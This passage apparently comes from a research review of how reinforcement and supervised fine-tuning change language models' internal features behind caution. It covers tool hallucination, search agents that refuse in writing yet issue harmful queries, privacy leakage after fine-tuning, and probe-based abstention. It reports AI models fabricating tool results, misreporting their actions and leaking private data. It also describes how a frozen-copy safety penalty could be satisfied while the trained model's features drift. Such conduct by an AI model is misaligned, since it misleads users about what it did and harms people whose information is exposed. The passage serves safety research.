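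Effective rank can also fall without any direction disappearing. If nine directions have equal variance and the variance of one grows a thousandfold, the effective rank drops from 9 to about 1.06, even though the other eight are unchanged. Later layers might still be able to read them.

Something like this may explain the results for the 8-billion-parameter version. Its late-layer rank fell to about two, yet its most likely next token stayed the same in 78 to 95% of the recorded states. Gan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's rank can collapse without changing what it predicts. That slightly overstates the result, since more than one prediction in five had changed at the low end of that range, but the link between rank and behavior was clearly weaker than in the smaller model.

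Ordinary precautions prevented the worst failures. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the agent trained at the highest learning rate passed and failed the same episodes as before GRPO. Gradually raising and then lowering the learning rate also prevented total failure. On different tasks with more room for improvement, GRPO raised success from 20% to 42%, while the rank went from 6.9 to 7.1. These results come from single checkpoints, but they show that reinforcement learning can substantially improve an agent without reducing its rank.

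The damaged agents failed because they wrote invalid actions, whereas an agent that has lost its caution issues a valid delete command when it should ask a question.

### How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged, though this may not rule out lasting damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference tuning. They found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. In the four models that learned from their own freshly sampled outputs, the range was 68.5% to 86.0%. Imitation training left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged.

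Some of those weights may have changed by amounts too small to record. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding can erase a smaller change.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on outputs it was already likely to write. The KL penalty made little difference. The updates were spread across almost all layers, and the update matrices had nearly full rank, over 99% of the maximum on average.

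Other researchers describe the same kind of training as low-rank. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the strongest direction of the weight update alone recovers much of the trained model's reasoning behavior. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) also find, in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, that the gains lie mainly in such rank-1 components, which they say carry mathematical reasoning but not the model's other knowledge. These findings are compatible with a full-rank update, because rank counts every direction in which the weights changed, however slightly, and one direction can still account for most of the effect on behavior.

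The rank of an update is also different from the rank of the activations, and even a rank-1 update can erase a feature. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the unit vector $v$ is the direction for "this request fits more than one target". The update

$$W' = W-(Wv)v^\top$$

has rank 1, but it makes $W'v$ equal to zero. The layer then responds identically to clear and ambiguous requests that differ only along $v$. Sparse or low-rank updates make widespread damage less likely, but they do not protect any particular feature.

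### Comparisons with imitation and effects on later learning

Reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model less than imitation does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned with GRPO. Two others imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one using solutions written with that model's long "thinking" mode on and the other using solutions written with it off. The table shows how far each copy's average activations drifted and its average score on four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction following and hallucination.

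| Model | Drift, mathematics | Drift, non-reasoning tasks | Score, non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.7 |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without thinking | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

On mathematics, GRPO caused less than half as much drift as either kind of imitation. On the non-reasoning tasks, it caused almost as much drift as imitation with thinking, but the two models' scores differed by 32 points. Drift alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has kept its abilities.

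Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation may trigger "representation collapse", but they measured the drift of activations rather than their rank. They tracked the average position of the activations along two directions and then averaged across layers, so opposite shifts in different layers can cancel out.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the answers, because the GRPO copy learned from its own answers and the others learned from a different model's. Schulz (2026) raises this objection to similar studies in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. One of those studies, *RL's Razor* (2025), found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs erases fewer earlier abilities than imitation does.

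In his own experiments, Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on the same prewritten answers in a simple button game, with the same number of rewards. In each pair, one copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's were assigned to answers at random. Both copies then learned a new game. The copy with consistent rewards learned faster in all 16 pairs, and its average gain in the probability of a correct answer was 8.7 percentage points larger.

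In an earlier experiment, the copies chose their own answers. Copies whose rewards depended on those answers later learned faster than copies with no reward training. When rewards did not depend on the answers, copies learned about as fast as those with no reward training, so even uninformative rewards did little harm. Copies that only imitated the successful copies' answers gained nearly as much, so much of the benefit came from practice.

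A verifiable reward depends on the model's answers, so these results suggest that a short reinforcement run could increase plasticity. But Schulz trained only part of a small model, for 64 updates, on a toy game whose rule the model had already learned. His experiments provide little evidence about whether thousands of updates on hard problems would reduce plasticity.

### Interference between problems

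The clearest resemblance between language models and game-playing agents is interference. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked how learning one problem affected others. The effect depends on the inner product of two gradients, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's account of spillover. When that product is negative, reinforcing one solution makes another less likely.

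As training continued, updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the original model had written to other problems. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than they had before training. On the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt score rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. This decline was common, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly doubled its single-attempt score on Minerva, from 8.3% to 15.8%, and also solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts.

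Clipping did not prevent the interference, as expected from Moalla and colleagues' account of PPO. The clipping violations remained stable in size on problems in the training batch but kept growing on other problems.

The KL penalty also offered weak protection, because it does little to stop a model from abandoning a behavior that was already uncommon. Suppose the reference model abstains on 10% of outputs for some question, and the trained model never abstains but otherwise writes the same kinds of answers. The divergence is only $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, so with $\beta=0.04$ the penalty for giving up abstention is about 0.004 in reward.

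Nguyen and colleagues replaced this penalty with the reverse comparison, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes very large when the model stops doing something the reference model did. They also trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then solved 30.4% of the Minerva problems on a single attempt and 71.7% within 256 attempts. They did not test abstention, and changing the penalty would not help a model that never abstained in the first place.

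Nguyen and colleagues interpret the growing interference as a sign that the model struggles to tell problems apart. It might suggest that the model's representations of different problems were becoming more alike, but the study measured only output probabilities. A simpler possible explanation is that the original model's solutions became less likely during training, and the log-probability of an unlikely token is more sensitive to changes in the weights.

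*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about representations. It reports that the activation vectors of different outputs often point in similar directions, which makes it harder for an update to change one output without affecting others, and it compares this to rank collapse. But pretrained language models often have closely aligned activations too, so the alignment may not come from reinforcement learning.

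### Output entropy and representation rank

Researchers also use "collapse" for a loss of variety in what a model writes. They usually measure this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token is certain.

Entropy can collapse while the representations stay the same. Suppose a model gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, so their probabilities are 73% and 27% and the entropy is 0.58. Multiplying the output layer's weights by ten changes the scores to 10 and 0. The first token is now almost certain and the entropy is about 0.0005, but no hidden activation has changed.

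An agent can also lose its features while its output entropy is high. Moalla and colleagues' collapsed Atari agents had lost all the features in their last hidden layer and chose actions almost at random.

A fall in entropy could reduce caution on its own. If a model answers a question 70% of the time and abstains 30%, tripling the difference between the two choices' scores reduces abstention to about 7%. If abstaining was the 70% choice, the same change raises it to about 93%. Lower entropy should therefore make a model abstain less where it already leaned toward answering and more where it leaned toward abstaining. If the model lost its feature for unanswerable questions, it would instead treat answerable and unanswerable questions more alike.

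The loss of varied solutions is ambiguous evidence for representation collapse. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement training made Tülu 3.1 better at solving competition problems within 16 attempts but worse within 256. They connect this to the falling rank of its representations, but lower output entropy could produce the same pattern without any loss of features. Nguyen and colleagues' modified training preserved both entropy and the number of solvable problems, but they did not measure rank.

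*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "rank collapse" differently, to mean a fall in the effective rank of GRPO's gradient. Its theory predicts this fall as the rewards within a group become more similar. The paper leaves measurements over a full training run to future work, and a low-rank gradient would not by itself mean that the activations had collapsed.

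### How strong the analogy is

The analogy with deep reinforcement learning is fairly strong for interference and weak for representation collapse. Training a language model on some problems can make it worse at others, and clipping does not prevent this. But measured changes in rank depend heavily on the training settings, and language models can keep much of their behavior after rank falls substantially.

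Loss of plasticity is an even less likely explanation for the disappearance of caution. Nguyen and colleagues' models became more accurate during training, so they could evidently still learn. The Llama model that stopped abstaining in Wei and colleagues' experiment could evidently still learn too.

A more informative experiment would save many checkpoints from an ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning run and test each one on matched answerable and unanswerable questions, measuring abstention, output entropy and how clearly the activations separate the two kinds of question. A drop in separation followed by a drop in abstention would support the erosion argument. If abstention disappeared while the separation remained, collapse could not explain the change.

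## What changes inside agents trained to use tools and search

Reinforcement learning can make an agent invent tools it does not have and send unsafe search queries. In both cases, researchers found that the model's activations had shifted after training, but a shift does not show that a feature behind caution is gone. The findings on unsafe queries fit better with the feature being intact and inputs having moved along it. The measurements on invented tools are too coarse to favor any of the four meanings of erosion.

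### Inventing a missing tool

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark based on 296 tools for tasks such as banking, travel and healthcare. Each tool comes with two requests that no model can fulfill without it. In the first test, the user names the tool, but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

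When a user told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant with a tool it lacked, the model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. DeepSeek-R1, which judged the replies, counted this kind of fabrication as a failure, along with any reply that answered the question directly without mentioning a tool.

Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tools. In one run the model wrote out its reasoning before calling a tool, and in another it called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same.

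| Model | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the thinking step is more closely tied to the failures than reinforcement learning itself. But the model's reward also rose by 0.23 with thinking and by only 0.06 without it, and perhaps any training that improved its tool use that much would also have made it this prone to using tools. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could test this on an early checkpoint from the thinking run with a reward near 0.28. If that checkpoint already failed much more than 41.4% of the time, thinking would be the better explanation.

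The training data give a simpler reason for the eagerness. Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so the model never trained on a task where it should have held back. The training also didn't make the agent much worse at following instructions in general. Its score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, fell from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

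### Mathematics, imitation and a thinking switch

More surprisingly, the failure rate also rose on both tests when Yin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that involve no tools. Ravikumar attributes this increase to a habit of always producing a number.

Training without tools can make a model call them less often. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. Reinforcement learning without access to this tool made Qwen2.5-VL nearly stop calling it. A small bonus for tool use made the model call the tool more, both on questions it could already answer and on ones it could not. The newer Qwen3-VL, which could already crop and zoom, changed much less.

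These results are consistent with the mathematics run. The judge also counted direct answers as failures, so a model that had stopped calling tools could still fail every request by making up an answer.

Imitation raised the failure rate too. On the test with no tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 34.8% of the time, and a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs failed 74.3%. However, DeepSeek built the second model from a mathematics model rather than from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so imitation may not explain the whole difference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed 62.5% of the time, and a related Llama model trained on R1's outputs failed 96.3%. When given an irrelevant tool, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already failed 99.7% of the time, so training could hardly raise its failure rate further.

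The most informative comparison is between Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on and off, which involves no training. When given an irrelevant tool, the 8-billion-parameter version failed 36.2% of the time with thinking off and 56.8% with it on. Switching modes leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot have erased a feature. A model can therefore invent many more tools without any erosion. But the effect was small when no tools were available, where the same model's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of only four replies.

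Not all thinking models fail often. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, failed 1.0% of the time with no tools, and its thinking version failed 4.4% of the time. DeepSeek R1 failed 17.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for DeepSeek V3. The thinking models failed more often, as they did among the smaller models, but a developer who saw only the jump to 90.2% would badly overestimate the usual effect of reasoning training.

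### Drift under the name of collapse

Yin and colleagues call their main internal finding "representation collapse", but they measured representation drift. They ran the same inputs through the original model and the mathematics-trained one, then compared the two sets of activations, $X$ and $Y$, using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad K=XX^\top,\quad L=YY^\top$$

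The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between the original activations for every pair of inputs, and $L$ contains the same similarities for the activations after training. HSIC measures how well the two patterns agree. CKA is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, and it does not change if all the activations are rotated together.

CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from the tool benchmark. The training changed how the model represents those requests relative to one another.

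But CKA does not measure how many directions the activations use, or show whether training preserved a particular feature. Suppose the activations encode two independent features with equal variance. If training makes the variance of one feature twenty times larger and leaves the other unchanged, CKA falls to about 0.74, even though a probe could still read both perfectly. If one feature instead has only 1% of the variance and training erases it, CKA stays above 0.999. Training could therefore erase a feature for "the tool this request needs is missing" with almost no change in CKA, or preserve it even when CKA drops sharply.

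The comparison also lacks a third kind of input, such as poems or history questions. We would expect some difference between mathematics problems and tool requests, because only the mathematics problems resemble the training data. If CKA had also fallen below 0.75 on poems or history questions, the drift would not be specific to tools.

Results from the tool-trained agent further weaken the case for a link between drift and behavior. Its CKA in the early layers fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88 on tasks like those in its training, and about as far on mathematics problems. The agent with the worst measured behavior thus showed no special drift on tool inputs, although these inputs came from SynTool rather than the benchmark. Huan and colleagues also found, when comparing GRPO with imitation, that similar drift could accompany very different scores.

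Yin and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish correct replies from failures using the mathematics-trained model's activations. From layer 20 onward, probes on the residual stream were about 64% accurate, a little over 14 percentage points above chance. Probes on the separate attention and MLP outputs beat chance by only 2 and 4 points on average.

The probes' 64% accuracy is weak, and they predict whether the reply fails rather than whether the right tool is available. They also describe only the trained model, so they cannot show what training changed. Researchers would need to probe and steer the model before and after training to tell whether its feature for a missing tool was removed, moved, disconnected from behavior, or left intact but activated differently by the same inputs.

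Models of this kind do have related features. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would fail a task without a tool. Across six models, the probes scored tasks that needed a tool above tasks that did not in 89 to 96% of pairs. But a probe can do this by detecting how difficult a task is, and the result doesn't show that the models represent whether a needed tool is missing.

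Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it called one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. In the late layers, just before the model's reply, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, and most errors arose between recognizing the need and acting on it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B most often erred by using the calculator when it did not need to, and Llama 3.2 3B by not using it when it should have. These results show what a disconnection between recognizing a need and acting on it might look like, but the study did not compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

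### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the agent that had learned to think before calling tools. The first was an instruction not to use any tool that the prompt did not explicitly provide. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the agent on pairs of better and worse replies. When the necessary tool was missing, the better reply was to say so and the worse one was to invent the tool. When the tool was available, the better reply was to use it and the worse one was to refuse to help. This second kind of pair was meant to keep the agent from becoming too passive.

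| Model | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Telling the agent not to use missing tools barely helped, whereas the instruction in *AbstentionBench* made reasoning models abstain more often. This could mean either that the agent no longer detected that a tool was missing, or that it did and called a tool out of habit. In the test with no tools, the agent may also have assumed the tool existed because the user named it.

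DPO undid about 60% of the rise in failures on the test with no tools, but it also removed about half the gain in reward. The resulting agent was still better at SynTool than the original model and still more likely to invent tools. Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off as unavoidable, but one instruction and one round of preference training are too little evidence for that conclusion. The recovery also doesn't show whether reinforcement fine-tuning eroded the internal features, because DPO could have restored a lost feature or taught the agent to use one it still had.

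### Calling a tool as the default

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how a model holds back a tool call by changing a single verb in long prompts. Qwen3-8B called a tool when the prompt told it to "write" a function, but replied in text when the verb was "discuss".

The researchers averaged the difference in layer 24 activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction. Adding this direction made the model call a tool on every held-out prompt where it had replied in text, and subtracting it stopped every call on the other held-out prompts. The direction worked less reliably in simulated customer-service conversations with long histories and many tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have written text.

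Calling a tool was the default. The part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call created a strong tendency to make one, and verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed that tendency. When Gong and colleagues removed the effect of five of these features, the model started calling tools on 25.5% of "discuss"-type prompts. They found more suppression than promotion of tool calls in all seven models they tested.

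This asymmetry makes the erosion argument more plausible for tool calls. If an agent acts by default and holds back only when certain features suppress the action, damaging those features would make it more likely to act. But a reward could have the same effect by strengthening the default. The study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The suppressing features also responded to requests that did not require a tool, and they may have no role when a tool is missing or an action is dangerous.

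Training can also change what triggers a tool call. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to associate superficial cues in the prompt with particular tools, whether or not the task needed those tools. These shortcuts largely disappeared when the cue and the task type matched in fewer than about 80% of the training examples. Such a shortcut can make an agent call tools too readily without removing any internal feature that would have inhibited the call.

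### Refusing in writing while searching

A model can refuse a request in writing and still act on it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models on harmful requests, each with a relevant web address and a tool for reading the page. The models called the tool on 7.8% to 89.9% of the requests, and 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal. But written refusals and tool calls are partly linked. Fine-tuning on written refusals alone reduced harmful calls in some models that could still use the tool for harmless requests.

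Access to tools can also weaken written refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models working with images refused harmful requests less reliably when they used tools.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), Yang, Padarha and colleagues compared search-enabled models before and after reinforcement learning. They used PPO and GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama 3.2 model (3 billion) to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point. A wrong answer could still earn 0.3 if the search results contained the correct one, so the reward favored queries that closely matched the question.

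The researchers gave the models harmful requests, and a judge model scored the written refusals and each search query from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. In ordinary use, refusal hardly changed. With Wikipedia search, the refusal score went from 91.8 to 92.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With web search, it fell slightly, from 95.8 to 91.1 for Qwen and from 98.8 to 97.2 for Llama. The trained models often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering.

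The trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its searches, and Llama's searches scored around 40. A developer who checked only written refusals would have missed the unsafe searches.

Yang and colleagues next tested what happened when the models searched before they could refuse. The safety of the searches fell by up to 69%. At worst, Qwen's score dropped from 72.3 to 22.7 and Llama's from 37.5 to 11.4. The trained models also tended to keep searching, using each query to pursue a different part of the harmful request, while the original Qwen model more often made a cautious search and stopped.

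Most of that fall comes from the test rather than from reinforcement learning. The percentages compare each trained model with its own score in ordinary use, although the paper presents them as a comparison with the instruction-tuned models. When the instruction-tuned models had to search early, they scored only 37.0 and 22.5. If these figures are comparable with the trained models' worst scores, reinforcement learning accounts for about 14 points in Qwen and 11 in Llama.

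The smaller effect still looks real. The researchers trained each of the 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search system only once, so chance could have affected the size of any one difference. But they report that search safety fell after training in both model families, at all four sizes and with both algorithms, and chance would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

When another test disrupted the models' refusals without making them search early, the Qwen model's search safety stayed at 60 or above. Searching before refusing evidently did more harm than not refusing at the start.

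### A shift along an existing direction

To study the change inside the models, Yang and colleagues looked for activation directions in the instruction-tuned models that affected search safety. The best direction for Qwen came from comparing activations on the same harmful requests with and without the early search, while Llama's came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Steering along these directions raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 in Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 in Llama. The steered models often turned instructions for doing harm into questions about its legal or ethical consequences.

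In Qwen, the search direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. This fits the behavior, because training could then change what the model searches for without changing whether it refuses in writing.

During GRPO training, the activations at the start of a search moved steadily toward the harmful end of the search direction. After 200 steps, their projections onto that direction were about 2.5 times as large as in the instruction-tuned models. Yang and colleagues infer that training shifted queries along a direction the model already had, rather than creating a new harmful representation.

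Of the four meanings of erosion, this result best fits the one in which a feature stays intact while inputs move along it. However, the researchers report steering only for the instruction-tuned models. They would need to steer the trained models too to establish that the direction still drives behavior after training. They also measured the shift in later layers than those where steering had worked best, and at the start of a query the activations may already reflect a decision to search for something harmful.

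The direction's sign is also unclear. The paper defines the direction as harmful minus harmless, yet adding a positive multiple of it made searches safer. The researchers probably reversed the sign in either the definition or the experiment, but readers need to know which before they can reproduce the result.

### A penalty that reads a frozen copy

Yang and colleagues then used the direction to prevent the shift. They repeated the GRPO training with a penalty in the reward:

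$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max(0,\ \hat h\cdot\hat d)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the harmful search direction and $\hat h$ is the activation vector at the marker that opens a search, both scaled to length 1. The penalty applies only when the activations point toward the harmful side. With $\lambda=16$, a projection of 0.04 subtracts 0.64 points, almost two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer.

The training used only ordinary factual questions. About 10% of Qwen's harmless searches and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side of the direction, which was enough for the penalty to have an effect. About 65% of Qwen's searches triggered the penalty during the first 25 steps, but fewer than 1% did by step 50. The penalty added only 0.3% to the computation in each step.

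After 200 steps, Qwen scored 39.7 for search safety under the early-search test, compared with 37.0 for the instruction-tuned model. Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions barely fell. The penalty therefore restored the original level of safety, as Yang and colleagues say, but that level was low, and many of the searches were still unsafe. The researchers also developed and evaluated the penalty with the same kind of test, so it might work less well in other situations.

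The penalty uses activations from a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, not from the model being trained. The frozen copy processes the text that the trained model writes, and the resulting score changes the reward. This encourages the trained model to write text that the copy represents as safe, but the trained model's own features could still move, weaken or disappear without triggering the penalty, as long as its text kept scoring as safe. Moalla and colleagues' penalty for game-playing agents, by contrast, directly limits changes in the activations of the network being trained.

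The frozen copy also processes the text only up to the marker that opens the search. The penalty therefore depends on the question, the reasoning before the search and any earlier searches in the same text, but not on the words of the query that follows. The safer queries must be an indirect result of changes in what comes before them.

The paper's control for the choice of direction is weak. Yang and colleagues replaced the search direction with a random one and found no improvement in safety. But none of the 30,016 training searches had a positive projection on that random direction, so the penalty never applied, and the run was equivalent to training without the penalty. Reversing the random direction would have made the penalty apply to every search, which would have been a better test of whether the harmful direction itself matters.

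In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers. It either stopped searching or searched for the placeholder word "query". Both behaviors avoid harmful searches but make the agent useless for search, so the model still needed a reward for answering questions.

### Privacy after supervised fine-tuning

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that fine-tuning selectively damages a feature behind caution. It studies contextual privacy, the practice of sharing personal information only where appropriate. All of its training was supervised fine-tuning, and it lists reinforcement learning as untested.

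Their main experiment closely resembles teaching an agent not to ask permission. They wrote two sets of replies to 3,000 requests for an office assistant. In one set, the assistant looked through emails, files and other records whenever they seemed useful, while in the other it asked the user first. Neither set contained an obvious privacy violation.

Models that learned from the first set became much worse at deciding what to share in unrelated situations. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 situations in which an agent with tools has access to sensitive information, their accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 98.1%. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5% in models that learned to ask first, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the larger drop.

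In one example from a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 had to write to a team lead requesting a different project. The original model mentioned changes in the user's schedule. After learning from the proactive replies, it also mentioned the user's professional license trouble, which it had found in private records.

Training on ordinary datasets caused smaller losses. Training two OpenAI models on emotional conversations or customer-support exchanges lowered their accuracy on PrivacyLens, a privacy test, by 17 to 24%. Their scores on AgentHarm, a test of explicitly harmful requests, changed by at most 2%. A model's handling of private information and its refusal of harmful requests can therefore change separately, as written refusal and search safety did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

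Supervised training on GSM8K caused no measurable loss of privacy, but GRPO on the same problems made Yin and colleagues' model invent more tools. A result for one form of caution may therefore not hold for another. The studies differ in their models, training methods and forms of caution, so comparing them does not show that one method is safer.

Goel and colleagues examined the internal effects in one model, Llama 3 8B, using 50 situations from PrivacyLens. In both the original and the fine-tuned model, they took the average activations for replies that protected information and subtracted the average for replies that leaked it. They then compared the two resulting directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.

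The privacy directions diverged sharply starting around layer 25, and their cosine similarity was −0.75 in the last layer. Directions for commonsense reasoning stayed closely aligned throughout. Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selectively damaged the model's representation of privacy norms, which they describe as more fragile than features for other tasks.

A feature can survive even when its direction reverses. If the activations for protective and leaky replies swapped places, the cosine would be −1, but a new probe could still separate them perfectly. The result is therefore more consistent with the feature having moved than with it having disappeared, although a cosine doesn't measure how far apart the two groups remain. Training a new probe and testing steering in the fine-tuned model would help settle which happened.

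The reversal may reflect the fine-tuned model's new preference for replies that leaked information, much as the falling scores on Cao and colleagues' probe just before the answer may reflect a new decision. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into output probabilities, the original model clearly favored protecting information only in the late layers. The fine-tuned model stayed close to neutral for most of the network and then favored leaking it. This pattern could reflect damage to a privacy feature or a new habit of sharing whatever is available.

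The claim about fragility rests on a narrow comparison, too. The fine-tuning data directly pushed the model to use personal information more freely but did not push it to change its commonsense reasoning. Privacy may have changed more because it was closer to what the data taught. To show that privacy features are unusually fragile, researchers would have to apply similar pressure to other features and see whether those change less.

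Another experiment in the study suggests that models can learn to ignore privacy without losing the ability to respect it. Goel and colleagues trained models on both sets of replies, adding a marker word to the request whenever the assistant should use information freely. The same models protected privacy when the word was absent and leaked more when it was present. Because their training also included replies that ask first, their features for caution may have survived better than those in models trained without such replies.

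This kind of practice reduced the damage when the researchers mixed the two sets without a marker word. With equal amounts of each, GPT-4o-mini's loss on PrivacyLens fell from 98.1% to about 65%. For the emotional conversations, they removed the 10% of examples whose activations pointed furthest from the protective direction. This reduced the same model's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%, so neither remedy fully restored privacy.

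## Models that recognize a problem and answer anyway

Language models often answer questions even when a probe on their activations can identify those questions as unanswerable. This counts against the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which a model answers because it has lost the feature for a missing fact or an impossible task. But most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it doesn't show whether the feature was stronger before reinforcement fine-tuning.

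### Signals during a chain of reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems from a set that Shi and colleagues had made by rewriting competition problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In many replies, the models invented the missing detail instead. One model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In other cases, the model kept reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that the problem could not be solved.

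The researchers interrupted the failing models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, to test whether the models had detected the flaw. More than half of the runs that had hit the token limit could produce a correct "I don't know" this way. That figure may be too high, because the researchers interrupted each run many times and seem to have counted it as a success if even one answer was correct. The models also often gave correct explanations when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but the question itself revealed that it was.

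The probes give better evidence. The researchers trained linear classifiers on activations from the models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, then averaged the predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose during the reasoning, to over 80% by the end for most models. To reach 80% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, a probe must flag at least 60% of the unanswerable ones. All five models abstained on fewer than 60%, so a probe this accurate must have flagged some problems that the model did not abstain on.

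Some of that accuracy may come from the model's own text, since a model that has already written "the problem lacks information" is easy to classify. Accuracy late in the response is therefore weak evidence of what the model detected when it first read the question. o3-mini had also rewritten all the unanswerable problems and none of the answerable ones, so the probes may have picked up traces of the rewriting.

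Liu and colleagues then used the probes to decide when to intervene during the reasoning and encourage the model to abstain. The table shows the results without and with this intervention.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable problems | Accuracy, answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
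| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The intervention did not change the models' weights, so the activations must already have contained enough information to support much more abstention. However, an outside classifier made the decision, and the models' own later layers may not have been able to use the same information. The study also has no checkpoints from before the models learned to reason, and the three R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek R1.

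### Impossible questions and the safety-refusal direction

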